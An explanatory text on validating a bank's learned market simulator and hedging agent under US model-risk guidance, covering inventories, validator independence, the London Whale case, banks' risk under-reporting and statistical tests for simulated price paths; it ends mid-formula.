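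### The seven parts of the running case

| Part | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies 2,520 days of index levels and implied volatilities | An outside data supplier |
| Learned market model | Generates the quarters on which the agent trains | Training data |
| Option pricing model | Values the sold options at the end of each simulated day | The simulated index level and volatility |
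| Objective | Turns gains and losses into the score that training improves | Market model, pricing model, assumed trading costs |
| Policy | Chooses how many units to hold | All of the above in training, live market data in use |
| Execution code | Turns the chosen holding into orders; a training version books simulated trades and charges costs | Policy, order system |
| Fallback hedge | Gives the standard delta hedge if the bank switches the agent off | Black-Scholes formula, live volatility |

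The option pricing model is easy to overlook. Suppose the bank here scores the agent on the expected shortfall of each day's result, because it values its trading book daily. It then needs a price for the unexpired options on every simulated day, and any error in that price distorts what the agent learns. A bank that scores its agent only at expiry doesn't need a pricing model, because the payout follows directly from the index level.

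In the earlier example of a fall from 100 to 95, a pricing model that kept volatility at 20% when it had risen to 25% would miss about 870 of the 1,340 loss, and the agent would have little reason to learn the smaller hedge that Zernikov's agents found. The market model therefore has to generate volatilities as well as index levels, and the pricing model has to use them.

The training data, the objective and the execution code are not models under the 2026 definition, but the bank should record them too. The objective may be a single line of code, but if a developer changes its level from 95% to 99%, training will concentrate on the worst 1% of days and produce a different policy from the same data. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to let only approved people change code and to log every change.

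Tracing the dependencies can also reveal a shared weakness. The policy and the fallback hedge both use live volatility. If they get it from the same data feed, a failure of that feed would disable both.

### Two sample entries

The table gives illustrative entries for the market model and the policy. The identifiers, job titles and dates are invented.

| Field | Market model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
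| Identifier and version | MM-1, version 3 | HP-1, version 2 |
| Status | Training finished, weights frozen | In use, weights frozen |
| Purpose | Generate daily index levels and volatilities for training hedging policies | Choose the daily index holding against sold options |
| Products | Three-month options on one US share index | The same |
| Restrictions on use | Not for pricing, VaR or capital | No other index, no longer options |
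| Inputs | Daily data for 2010 to 2019, data set D-1 | Index level, volatility, days to expiry, current holding |
| Component models | None | Trained in MM-1 version 3, with pricing model PR-4 in the score |
| Outputs and their users | Simulated quarters, used to train HP-1 | Target holding, sent to execution code EX-2 |
| Known limitations | No data from 2008 or 2020; the agent's trades do not move prices | Those of MM-1 and PR-4 |
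| Owner | Head of quantitative research | Head of index options trading |
| Developer and validator | One named person for each | One named person for each |
| Validation | Completed September 2026, next due September 2027 | Completed October 2026, next due September 2027 |
| Expected to remain valid | One year | No longer than MM-1 |

The policy's entry records the exact version of the market model it was trained in. If someone later finds that version 3 mishandled dividends, the bank can look up every policy trained in that version. The policy also stops being valid when the market model does, even though the frozen policy never calls the market model when it trades. If the simulated market no longer resembles the real one, what the policy learned there is out of date.

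Under the 2011 guidance, any variation of a model that warrants its own validation gets its own inventory entry, cross-referenced to the other variations. A policy retrained on newer data would normally qualify and would need its own approval.

The simulated data need little storage. A million quarters of 63 days contain 63 million index levels, which take up about half a gigabyte, and including the volatilities doubles that. The bank could instead store the random seeds from which the frozen model generated the paths, if it also keeps the software that ran the model.

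### Why banks may leave out the simulator

A bank that builds its inventory from the programs running on its trading systems will find the policy but miss the market model, which ran months earlier on a research computer. The market model's developers may think of it as test equipment, and no manager reads its output. Unlike a VaR model, which produces a number for a daily report, it produces millions of price paths that only a training program uses.

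The wording of the 2026 guidance makes it easier to leave a market model out of the inventory. The inventory in the 2011 guidance covered models in use, under development or "recently retired". The 2026 guidance mentions only models under development or in use, and a market model that has finished training its agent is arguably neither. The bank should count the market model as in use for as long as any policy trained in it is trading.

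Research on back-testing engines, a related kind of software, shows what can go wrong. These programs replay past prices, carry out a strategy's trades, deduct costs and report the return. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) ran 15 strategies through five engines, four of them open-source libraries and one written for the study as a reference. Each strategy traded 30 separate groups of six S&P 500 shares from 2020 to 2024, at a cost per trade of zero, 0.18%, 0.36% or 0.60%.

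All five engines agreed exactly on the strategy that had no trading costs. They diverged when there were costs, but for 12 of the 15 strategies, the largest gap between any two engines was under 0.5% of the total return. The gap reached 3.71% for a strategy that replaced its whole portfolio every month at a cost of 0.36%. No engine turned a profitable strategy into an unprofitable one.

Yin and colleagues estimate that the largest gap amounts to about $37 million a year on a $1 billion portfolio. That is probably too high, because it treats a relative difference in five-year returns as a yearly loss of capital. They also report that the engines' five-year returns differed by 1.0 percentage points for that strategy and 2.3 for a similar one, which suggests $2 million to $5 million a year.

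The defects they found while setting up the comparison are more worrying. Backtrader, a popular library, divides the commission rate by 100 by default, so a cost of 0.18% becomes 0.0018%. Another library, NautilusTrader, stopped after 62 of 1,258 trading days without reporting an error. The researchers fixed Backtrader and excluded NautilusTrader, so the small gaps in the main results are between engines that had already passed a check. A bank that used one engine without comparing it with another could have a much larger error.

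Such a mistake would do more harm in training than in a back-test. In the running case, a hundredfold error would cut the apparent cost of a quarter's trading from 130 to 1.30. A back-test would then overstate the profit of a fixed strategy, but an agent in training would also learn to trade as if trading were almost free, and the bank would pay the real costs later.

Yin and colleagues also assert that institutions validate their strategies but not the simulators that produce the results. This is plausible but unproven, because they surveyed no banks and inferred it from the fact that the 2011 guidance doesn't include back-testing engines among its examples. The guidance did not exempt simulators, since it called for inventories to include component models and for strict control of code.

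They recommend checking results with at least two independent engines of different design. The bank could do this by running the frozen policy on the same simulated paths through separately written accounting code. With costs set to zero, the results should match, and a difference would point to a bug. The comparison cannot show whether the simulated prices are realistic, because every engine would receive the same paths. The study covered only share portfolios with costs proportional to trade size, so the gaps it found may differ in size for option hedging.

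### Rating the parts

An inventory also records how risky each model is, which determines how much validation it gets. Under the 2026 guidance, a model's risk depends on its materiality (exposure and purpose) and its inherent risk. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and the number and importance of its assumptions, and it also depends on the quality of the inputs and the limits of the data. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies give no formula for combining materiality and inherent risk, so each bank has to devise its own scale.

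Until the bank has set and tested limits on how far the agent can depart from the standard hedge, the size of the whole book is a safer measure of the agent's exposure than the current difference between the two hedges. In the $10 billion book, with options on 100 million units, the standard hedge holds 56 million units when the index is at 101, and the agent holds 54 million. That difference is worth about $202 million. Without limits, the agent could sell all its units, and the difference would grow to about $5.7 billion.

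A bank should record the market model's exposure as the combined exposure of every policy trained in it. The model places no trades, so a bank that looked at it alone might rate its exposure as zero. If the bank trained a second policy in the same market for a $5 billion book, the market model's exposure would rise from $10 billion to $15 billion, although neither policy's own exposure would change.

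The OCC's examiner framework instead starts from consequences, human oversight and the authority handed to the system ("transfer of agency"). Morrison Foerster lists other factors a bank may consider, including whether it can reverse a decision, how well it can explain one, where the system came from and what else depends on it. The table applies both methods to the $10 billion book, with an agent that sends its own orders.

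| Part | Materiality | Inherent risk | Consequences and transfer of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market model | High, through the policy | High: a learned network and only forty separate quarters | Severe consequences, no authority to act |
| Option pricing model | High, through the policy | Moderate: a known formula with known faults | Severe consequences, no authority to act |
| Policy | High | High: a learned network that inherits the market model's errors | Severe consequences, full authority over the hedge |
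| Execution code | Not rated, because it is not a model | Not rated | Severe consequences, authority to send orders |
| Fallback hedge | High while in use | Low to moderate: simple and well understood | Severe consequences, but a trader decides |

The two methods differ most over the execution code. The April guidance excludes it as rule-based software, but it resembles the simple agent with authority over transactions in the OCC's example. A bug that sent each order twice would be costly however good the policy was. Conversely, someone who looked only at transfer of agency would rate the market model low, although its errors could affect every trade.

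A sensible rule is to give each part the higher of its two ratings. If a trader had to approve each order, the policy's agency rating would fall but its materiality rating would not, because the book would be the same size. The validator would still have to test the policy thoroughly, since a trader who sees a target of 54 million units may be unable to tell quickly whether 52 million would be better.

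### Market models bought from a vendor

A bank may buy its market model or rent access to one. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC expected vendors to explain a model's design and intended use, supply test results, state its limitations and report on its performance over time. They also told banks to find out what data the vendor had used and whether those data represented the bank's own situation. For a learned market model, a bank would want at least:

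- the dates, instruments and sources of the training data, and any periods the vendor removed
- what the model generates (index levels alone, or volatilities as well) and the measure of realism that its training improved
- test results for crises as well as for ordinary years
- the conditions in which the vendor knows the model to be unreliable
- notice of every update, and the right to keep using an old version

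The agencies accepted in 2026 that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. They still regard validation of the product as important, whether the bank's own staff or an outside party does it. Under the third-party guidance proposed in September, banks would also remain liable for what outside providers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

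Without the code, a bank has to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, as the 2011 guidance recognized. The missing code matters less for a market model, because the bank can generate as many paths as the contract allows. It can change the starting volatility and see whether the paths respond sensibly, or compare them with paths from a Heston model. It can also look for events that never occur in the paths. If 10,000 generated quarters contain no one-day fall of 10%, the bank can be roughly 95% confident that the model produces such falls less than about once in 210,000 trading days, or 830 years. The S&P 500 fell by about 12% in one day in March 2020.

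If the vendor lets customers set the random seed, the bank can rerun the same request with the same seed each month and compare the paths. A difference would suggest that the vendor has changed the model. The bank also needs a plan for losing the vendor. A frozen policy would keep trading, but the bank could not retrain it or investigate a fault in the market model it was trained in.

Missing information about the training dates is harder to work around. Suppose the bank plans to test its agent on real prices from 2020 to 2023, but the vendor trained the market model on data up to 2024. The agent would then have trained in a market partly built from the test years, and its results would look better than they should. Generated paths that closely match real quarters from those years would suggest this overlap, but the bank couldn't rule it out just because it found no such matches. If the vendor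 won't give the dates, the bank can only be sure that the training data excludes prices from after it received the model.

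## Choosing validators who are independent of the developers

Each model in the inventory has a named developer and a named validator. The validator must be able to find faults in the developer's work and must gain nothing by overlooking them. It is hard to find such a validator for a learned market model, because the few people in the bank who understand the model well are often the ones who built it.

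### How the 2011 guidance sought independence

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC generally wanted validators who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. They did not treat this separation as a goal in itself, and they let developers do some of the testing as long as an independent party reviewed that work critically and did further checks.

Separating validators from developers does not by itself give validators a reason to review models carefully. A validator whose bonus does not depend on a model's approval may still lose nothing by approving a bad one. The two agencies therefore suggested tying validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews.

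Validators also needed explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to take their findings to more senior people. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. The San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter that sent the guidance to banks in the western US, counts the actions taken on reviewers' findings as a sign of a good validation process.

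The Federal Reserve and OCC likewise looked for a pattern of cases in which validation had led a bank to change a model or its use. A group that has reviewed 200 models without changing any is probably not challenging them. Because validators can fill a long list of changes with trivial corrections, someone has to read the cases. Internal auditors would suit that job, since the agencies expected them to judge whether validators had the right incentives, skills and standing. The agencies expected auditors who had done validation work to stay out of that assessment.

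### Why traders are weak challengers

Traders work with the hedging agent every day and suffer if it hedges badly, so they have reason to question it. The Federal Reserve and OCC valued such questions from model users but warned banks not to rely on them. Users concentrate on whatever affects their own results or pay, and they are less likely to question an output that favors them. They may also take good results as proof that model risk is low.

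Suppose the simulator in the running case charges ten times the real cost of trading. The agent learns to trade too rarely, its results suffer and the traders complain. Now suppose the simulator produces too few sudden jumps. The estimate of expected shortfall is then too low, and if the bank uses it to set the desk's limits, the desk can run a larger book. Nobody on the desk has a reason to complain until the index jumps.

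### The change of wording in 2026

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They still call for effective challenge and mention conflicting incentives between development and validation groups, but they no longer discuss validators' pay or a record of changed models.

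The new guidance differs less from the 2011 guidance than it first appears to, since the earlier version already told banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. The change is that a bank whose developers validate one another's models no longer has to justify this as an exception and need only show that the reviews are good.

The best argument for the new wording is that few people have the relevant expertise. A separate validator who has never trained a generative model may confirm that the documents are complete but miss that the model cannot produce a market crash, a flaw that a developer from another team might spot quickly.

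The older approach is easier for outsiders to check. A director can see from an organization chart whom a validator reports to, but judging the rigor of a review takes nearly as much skill as doing it. Managers who want a model approved also tend to think a quick review was rigorous enough. A bank can set reporting lines before there is pressure to approve a particular model.

The 2026 guidance also accepts that a bank may use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, with limits or closer monitoring in the meantime. The 2011 guidance allowed temporary exceptions too. Under both, the people who declare the need urgent may be the ones who benefit from the model.

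### The London Whale

This happened at JPMorgan in January 2012, nine months after the Federal Reserve and OCC issued the 2011 guidance. The bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested surplus deposits, traded credit derivatives from London in such volume that market participants nicknamed its trader the London Whale. Most of the detail comes from *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and from the 2013 report of the bank's own management task force.

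The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. In January the CIO's VaR rose so far that the whole bank exceeded its VaR limit of $125 million on four days in a row, and senior management temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. The CIO considered its existing VaR model too conservative and was already preparing a new one. It pressed for quick approval, which the bank's Model Review Group gave at the end of the month. The CIO's reported VaR fell at once from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and left room for more trades.

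The Model Review Group was not part of the CIO, so the bank formally had roughly the separation that the 2011 guidance called for. But the task force found that the group's review was not rigorous enough. The reviewers had concentrated on the method and on test results that the CIO supplied, and there was some evidence that they hurried because of the pressure. The model's developer worked for the CIO and had never built a VaR model before. Staff ran the model by manually copying data between spreadsheets. The reviewers asked the CIO to automate this process but approved the model without waiting for it to do so.

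One of the spreadsheets measured how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates, when it should have divided by their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, dividing by the average, 105, gives 9.5%, while dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. Because the sum is always twice the average, the error halved every measured move and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

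In May the bank withdrew the new model and restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The model removed one warning just as the traders were adding to their positions, though it did not cause the trades, and other warnings also failed. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's various risk limits in the first four months of the year. It also criticized the OCC, which had heard about the breach and the new model but did not follow up.

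There is reason to doubt the bank's own report on its senior managers. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the report an "inside job" and pointed out that the task force described its views of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as consistent with the conclusions Dimon had already reached. The report's account of the model review is more credible because it is unflattering to the bank. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, later said that the bank had strengthened its model review group and reviewed all its market VaR models (IBTimes UK, *JP Morgan Earnings*).

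JPMorgan had a separate review group, but it seems to have been less rigorous partly because a powerful business line was in a hurry. Supporters of the 2026 wording can point out that the group failed for lack of rigor despite being separate, but telling the reviewers to be rigorous would not have removed the pressure. According to an anonymous case study on the website Forensic Legibility, the real fault was letting the office under the limit propose changes to the measurement used to judge its compliance. A narrower rule might have helped. If a new model lowers the reported risk of a desk that is in breach, the bank could keep the limit tied to the old model until validators have explained the difference. In their 2011 guidance, regulators already recommended testing the old and new versions of a model side by side against actual outcomes.

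### Whether banks' models lean towards low risk

The London Whale could have been a rare failure, but several studies have looked for a more general pattern of banks reporting less risk when they are short of capital.

Large banks have an incentive to understate their risk because the rules let them use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Under the Basel rules of the time, capital for trading risk was a multiple of the ten-day VaR. The multiple was three if a bank's losses exceeded VaR on no more than four days in a year, and it rose to four at ten days. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million, so it should hold $300 million of capital. If it reports $80 million, it needs only $240 million. Even if the multiple later rises to four, it needs $320 million, just $20 million more than an honest bank. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes the same trade-off between lower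 capital now and a possible penalty later.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested this on 16 large commercial banks from the US, Canada and Europe. Their main sample has 497 quarterly observations of individual banks from 2002 to 2013. A correct 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter however risky the bank's bets are, because a riskier book should also have a higher VaR. If exceptions become more frequent when a bank's capital is low, the bank is probably understating its risk.

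They found that a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity capital was followed by 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter. The estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks common to all of them in a quarter. Reported VaR also responded less to past market volatility when a bank had little capital, which suggests that banks used their discretion over volatility settings.

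A weak bank might have a bad model that fails in a crisis, and exceptions did cluster in 2007 to 2009. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks on either side of the boundary at which regulators start to raise the multiple. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank that already has five has less reason to avoid another. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as those just below it. Bad models would also put more banks above the boundary, so the test assumes that model quality does not change sharply there, which is reasonable but cannot be proved.

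*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares different banks' estimates of the probability that the same borrower will default. The comparison is possible because banks that share a large loan each make their own estimate. The data cover 15 banks and 14,870 loan facilities from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities for the same borrowers. The gap between low- and high-capital banks was as large as one percentage point, which could raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33%.

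Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates on the loans, which suggests that the reported numbers left out information the banks used in setting prices, and that the banks were not simply more optimistic. The bias was larger for big loans, risky loans and loans to private companies, where a bank has more to gain or more room for judgment. On average, only 2.4 of the 15 banks reported on a given loan, so the study measures disagreement between a few banks and cannot show which of them was right. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), keeps the main conclusion.

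A German study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, which Plosser and Santos summarize, comes closer to measuring the error itself. Banks reported lower default probabilities for loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' own models than for loans under a standard formula, but the loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often.

Such a bias can get past a validator who checks each choice separately, because each may be defensible by itself. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that reported risk differs systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the price history, and that banks with little equity choose less conservative methods. The developers in the running case also chose a price history, 2010 to 2019, that leaves out two crashes.

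These studies show that validation did not remove the bias. Most of the loan data come from after April 2011, when the guidance was in force for US banks. None of the studies compares banks with strong validation to banks with weak validation, so they can't show how much worse the models would have been without validation.

Evidence in favor of validation is harder to find, partly because there is no public record of models that validators reject before use. Begley and colleagues counted only 0.15 exceptions a quarter from 2010 to 2013, but this is weak evidence about the reviewers, since VaR models with the crisis in their data will overstate risk in calmer years. The European Central Bank's review of banks' internal models, which ended in 2021, is a better example. Its inspectors examined models at 65 banks, and the corrections raised those banks' risk-weighted assets by about 12%, or €275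 billion. Reviewers with enough skill and power can evidently get models changed, though these reviewers worked for the supervisor, and the banks' own validators had let the faults through.

The incentive to save capital applies only weakly to the hedging agent, because its market model is not used to set capital and the bank loses its own money if the agent hedges badly. The bank as a whole therefore wants an accurate market model. The traders and developers may still want one that makes the agent look good, especially if their bonuses or the size of the book depend on reported risk.

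### Who can judge a learned market model

A validator of the market model needs to know how generative networks fail, how index and volatility data behave, and what the desk does with the agent. Few people have all this knowledge, so the bank will probably have to combine reviewers:

- The developers know the most and have the largest stake. They can run routine tests, but someone else should choose the tests and repeat some of them.
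- Option traders know which market moves hurt the book, and they can say whether a generated quarter looks plausible.
- Staff who validate pricing models understand volatility and hedging but may never have trained a neural network.
- Machine learning staff from another part of the bank can read the code. They may need help to see that a volatility that never jumps is a serious fault.
- Consultants or academics can fill a gap in skills. The 2011 guidance wanted a written scope of work for them and someone inside the bank able to understand their results.

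One validator outside the trading business could workably make the approval decision and draw on the others for advice. If two teams in the bank build market models, they could review each other's, which the 2026 wording seems to allow. But both teams may share the same assumptions, and each has a reason to be lenient if it expects leniency in return. Their reviews are therefore useful as criticism, but the bank would have weak grounds for approving a model based on them alone.

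### What the validators need access to

JPMorgan's reviewers relied heavily on test results from the office that wanted the model. This mistake would be even easier to make with a learned market model, because the developers can generate a million simulated quarters and show the reviewers a few thousand. The validators need enough access to the model to produce their own evidence.

| Access | What it lets validators do |
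|---|---|
| Raw training data and the code that prepares it | Recalculate the daily moves and check which dates the developers left out |
| Weights and training code | Retrain the market model from a different random start and see whether the generated market changes |
| The right to run the simulator | Choose the starting conditions and generate fresh quarters |
| Discarded versions | Find out why the developers preferred the version they submitted |

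The raw data matter because some errors can't be detected in later steps. Suppose the preparation code made the London Whale mistake and halved every daily move. An index with 20% volatility would then appear to have 10%, and the three-month options, worth about 3,990, would appear to be worth about 1,990. A well-trained market model would reproduce the halved data accurately, so a validator who compared the generated paths only with the prepared data would find an excellent match and miss the error.

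Access to discarded versions lets the validator check how the developers chose what they submitted. The developers might train ten market models from different random starts, train a policy in each, and submit the pair with the lowest expected shortfall. Even in good faith, they could end up choosing the market model with the fewest price jumps. The market model in the inventory is version 3, so the validator should at least ask what was wrong with versions 1 and 2.

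### AI tools as reviewers

Language models could do part of this work. In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*, Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025) describe a system they built at the card company Discover. One team of language-model agents builds credit models and writes the documentation. A second team reviews models, with separate agents that check the documentation for compliance, rebuild the model, assess its conceptual soundness and analyze its outcomes. Each team has a "judge" agent, and people can intervene. The researchers tested the teams on data about card fraud, card approvals and portfolio credit risk, and report that both were effective and robust.

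This is encouraging for routine checks, but validating a learned simulator is a different task from validating a credit model, and published evidence from banks is still thin in 2026. Language models have improved greatly since that paper appeared in April 2025, so a bank would learn more from running its own trial. It could prepare twenty copies of the market model and its code, plant one known fault in each of ten, and count the faults the AI reviewer finds and the false alarms it raises. The faults could include the halved moves and a commission rate divided by 100, like the default that Yin and colleagues found in a back-testing library.

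Such a tool is well suited to rebuilding the market model from its documentation, which would show whether the documentation is complete, and to writing the second accounting engine that Yin and colleagues recommend. It could also read all the code, which a human reviewer rarely has time to do.

An AI reviewer isn't automatically independent of the developers, even though it has no bonus at stake. If the developers wrote their code with one language model and the validators check it with the same one, both teams may miss the same errors. If the developers also write the reviewer's instructions, they decide what it checks. The validators should therefore write the instructions and choose the tool, preferably one that uses a different model from the developers'. They should also keep a record of each run, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Okpala and colleagues,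 for example, kept the randomness of their agents low but not at zero.

The AI reviewer falls outside the 2026 guidance even if the market model does not, so the bank has to devise its own controls for the reviewer. The validator named in the inventory, who is accountable for that decision, should still decide whether to approve the market model.

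## Testing the learned market model

The validators now have the market model's weights, code and training data, and must decide whether it is good enough to train the hedging agent in. They start with its conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and data. Because nobody wrote the assumptions down, most of the evidence has to come from running the model.

### Soundness without a theory

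In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked developers to document the reasons for every modeling choice and to compare their design with alternatives. Developers who choose the Heston model can cite research showing that volatility drifts back to a long-run level. Developers of a learned market model have no equation of this kind to justify, but they would still have to document why they chose the number of past days the network sees, the random noise it starts from, the measure of realism it was trained to improve, and the years of data it learned from.

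A validator can predict some of a market model's flaws from its design. An ordinary network can stretch its random input by only a limited factor, so if that input follows a normal distribution, the network will generate too few extreme moves. For Quant GANs (2020), an early neural simulator of market returns, Wiese and colleagues trained one network to generate returns and a second to distinguish them from real ones. They transformed the data to remove the extreme moves before training, and the simulator reverses the transformation on its output (Cetingoz and Lehalle, *Synthetic Data for Portfolios*, 2025). If a market model starts from normal noise and has no such remedy, the validator should expect it to produce too few crashes.

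In 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accepted that interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than a review of theory. An interpretability measure shows how a model's inputs affect its outputs. Validators could give the market model two recent histories that differ only in yesterday's move, which is zero in one and a 3% fall in the other, and compare the volatility of the next simulated month. If volatility isn't higher after the fall, the model doesn't reproduce the well-known tendency of share prices to become more volatile after they drop.

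Two benchmarks are easy to build: a Heston model fitted to the same ten years of data, and a block bootstrap, which makes new quarters by joining randomly chosen stretches of real days. If the learned model cannot beat them on data it has not seen, the bank gains nothing from the extra complexity. Close agreement among all three would be weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use data from the same decade.

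### Sensitivity and extreme inputs

Sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs or parameters slightly to see whether the outputs change by more than expected. A single weight in a neural network has no meaning by itself, so the validators should vary the developers' choices instead. They could retrain the market model from ten random starts, or leave out one year of data at a time. The S&P 500 fell by more than 10% in three of the 40 calendar quarters from 2010 to 2019, one of them in 2011. If leaving out 2011 cut the simulated frequency of such quarters from 7% to 2%, the agent's preparation for a crisis would depend on a few weeks of data.

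The Federal Reserve and OCC also suggested varying several inputs together to find interactions. The validators could start the simulator at 30% volatility after a sharp fall, and again at 30% after a sharp rise. Real markets behave differently in the two cases, but a model that tracks only the level of volatility would simulate both the same way.

Extreme inputs show where the model stops working. The VIX, an index of one-month implied volatility, never closed above 48 in the training decade but passed 80 in both 2008 and 2020. The validators should therefore start some simulated quarters at 80. Nobody knows exactly what should follow, but in both crises volatility subsided over weeks and months. Simulated volatility that dropped to 20 the next day, or kept rising without limit, would be clearly wrong. The validators can lower the starting level until the paths look reasonable to find the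 upper end of the model's validated range, the conditions under which tests have shown it to work.

### Known regularities and arbitrage

Researchers usually begin with the regularities that nearly all share indices display, known as stylized facts. Three matter most here:

- Fat tails: extreme moves are far more common than under a normal distribution. A standard measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the returns' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution. The S&P 500's fall of 6.7% on August 8, 2011 was about seven standard deviations of that decade's daily moves, which a normal distribution would produce once in billions of years.
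- Volatility clustering: large moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction. The correlation between one day's return and the next is close to zero, but the correlation between the sizes of returns stays positive for weeks.
- Falls raise volatility: the correlation between today's return and volatility over the following days is negative.

These tests catch crude failures, but they summarize a whole decade in a few numbers. One or two days can dominate the kurtosis, so a model can match it and still put crashes in implausible places. Cetingoz and Lehalle complain that evaluation in finance often consists of checking a small set of stylized facts by eye and comparing the output with the training data, frequently with no test on unseen data and little analysis of the intended use.

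Option prices also need a test for arbitrage, a trade that can make money and can never lose any. Suppose a market model generated prices for three-month calls at strikes of 95, 100 and 105. At 20% volatility, Black-Scholes gives 6.89, 3.99 and 2.06. If the model instead priced the middle option at 4.60, an agent could sell two of them for 9.20, buy one of each of the others for 8.95, and keep 0.25 with no risk of a later loss. In training, it would learn to do this as often as possible. The price of the middle option must therefore never exceed the average of its neighbors' prices. Similar rules link prices at different expiry dates.

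The agent in the running case trades only the index, so a trend in the simulated index is a bigger danger. The S&P 500 rose by about 11% a year in the training decade. An agent that learns in such a market may bet on rising prices instead of hedging, by holding extra units because they usually gain. Holding 100 extra units would earn about 275 a quarter. The developers can remove the average rise from the generated paths, and the validators should check that they did. A simulated market with no trend and no arbitrage can still be unrealistic, as Black-Scholes shows.

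### Distance from real paths

A more general approach measures how far the generated data are from real data overall. For single numbers such as daily returns, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. *TradeFM* (2026), a simulator of trades and orders, scored between 0.013 and 0.043 on months excluded from its training data, depending on the interval used to calculate returns. A hand-written model of clustered orders scored between 0.039 and 0.101. The distance does not measure whether the returns occur in a realistic order, because shuffling them would leave it unchanged.

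Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare entire paths. It needs a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two paths are:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent real paths, $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent generated paths, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over such pairs. If real paths resemble generated paths as much as they resemble one another, the terms cancel. To judge whether a distance is too large to be due to chance, the validators can pool the two sets, split the pool at random many times and recompute the distance for each split. An original distance larger than 95% of the recomputed ones indicates a real difference.

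This test often misses differences when there is little data. *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (Alden, Horvath and Issa, 2025) studies a popular kernel that describes a path by its signature, a series of terms that capture progressively finer features of its shape. It finds that, in most cases, the standard test has a high probability of accepting two different processes as the same. One reason is that the terms shrink quickly. The $m$-th is at most $L^m/m!$, where $L$ is the path's total movement. For 63 daily moves of about 1%, $L$ is 0.63, so the first term can reach 0.63 but the third only 0.04, and the finer features barely affect the result. Multiplying every path by a constant greater than 1 before the comparison gives the later terms more weight, and the paper shows that the choice of constant strongly affects the test's reliability.

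The kernel also determines which faults the test can find. Some developers train their simulators by minimizing an MMD, and *Generating Financial Time Series by Matching Random Convolutional Features* (2026) points out that such training cannot correct a mismatch that the MMD does not detect. Validators should therefore use a different measure from the one used in training.

The validators also need data that the model has not seen. The bank will want to keep the years after 2019 for judging the agent itself, so the validators could instead train five copies of the market model, leaving a different pair of years out of each, and compare each copy with the years it missed. Each comparison would have only eight separate quarters of real data, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the model matches the market. The validators could also use data from before 2010, which include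 the 2008 crash, though markets have changed since then.

Cetingoz and Lehalle show that generating more synthetic paths reduces only the random error, not the error of the learned model. If the true expected shortfall of a hedge is 1,500 and the market model implies 1,200, simulating more quarters only brings the estimate closer to 1,200. Real data give much less precise estimates. A 10% fall in 3 of 40 observed quarters is consistent with a true frequency anywhere from about 1.6% to 20%.

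### Forecasts from the current state, and copied data

A hedging agent acts on current conditions, so the market model must be accurate in calm and turbulent periods separately. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests for simulators of stock exchange orders. To check accuracy under different conditions, it sorts the data into ten groups by some variable, measures the distance between real and simulated data within each group, and averages the results.

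The validators could sort the decade's 2,520 trading days by implied volatility into ten groups of 252. For each day, a copy of the model trained without that year's data forecasts the level below which the next return should fall 5% of the time. The return should fall below that level on about 13 days in each group, or 126 days in all. A model that did not account for current volatility could still produce a total of 126, with two in the calmest group and 35 in the most turbulent, and a count over the whole decade would not reveal the fault. Grouping by volatility cannot detect a fault that depends on something else, such as the number of days since the last crash.

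Errors also grow as a simulated path gets longer, because each generated step becomes an input to the next. Nagy and colleagues found this growth in all the models they tested. For the running case, the validators should compare both day 1 and day 63 of the generated quarters with real data.

A model that simply repeats its training data would do very well on most of these tests. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) defines a generated sample $\hat{x}$ as memorized if

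$$\|\hat{x}-x^{(1)}\|^2 \le c\,\|\hat{x}-x^{(2)}\|^2$$

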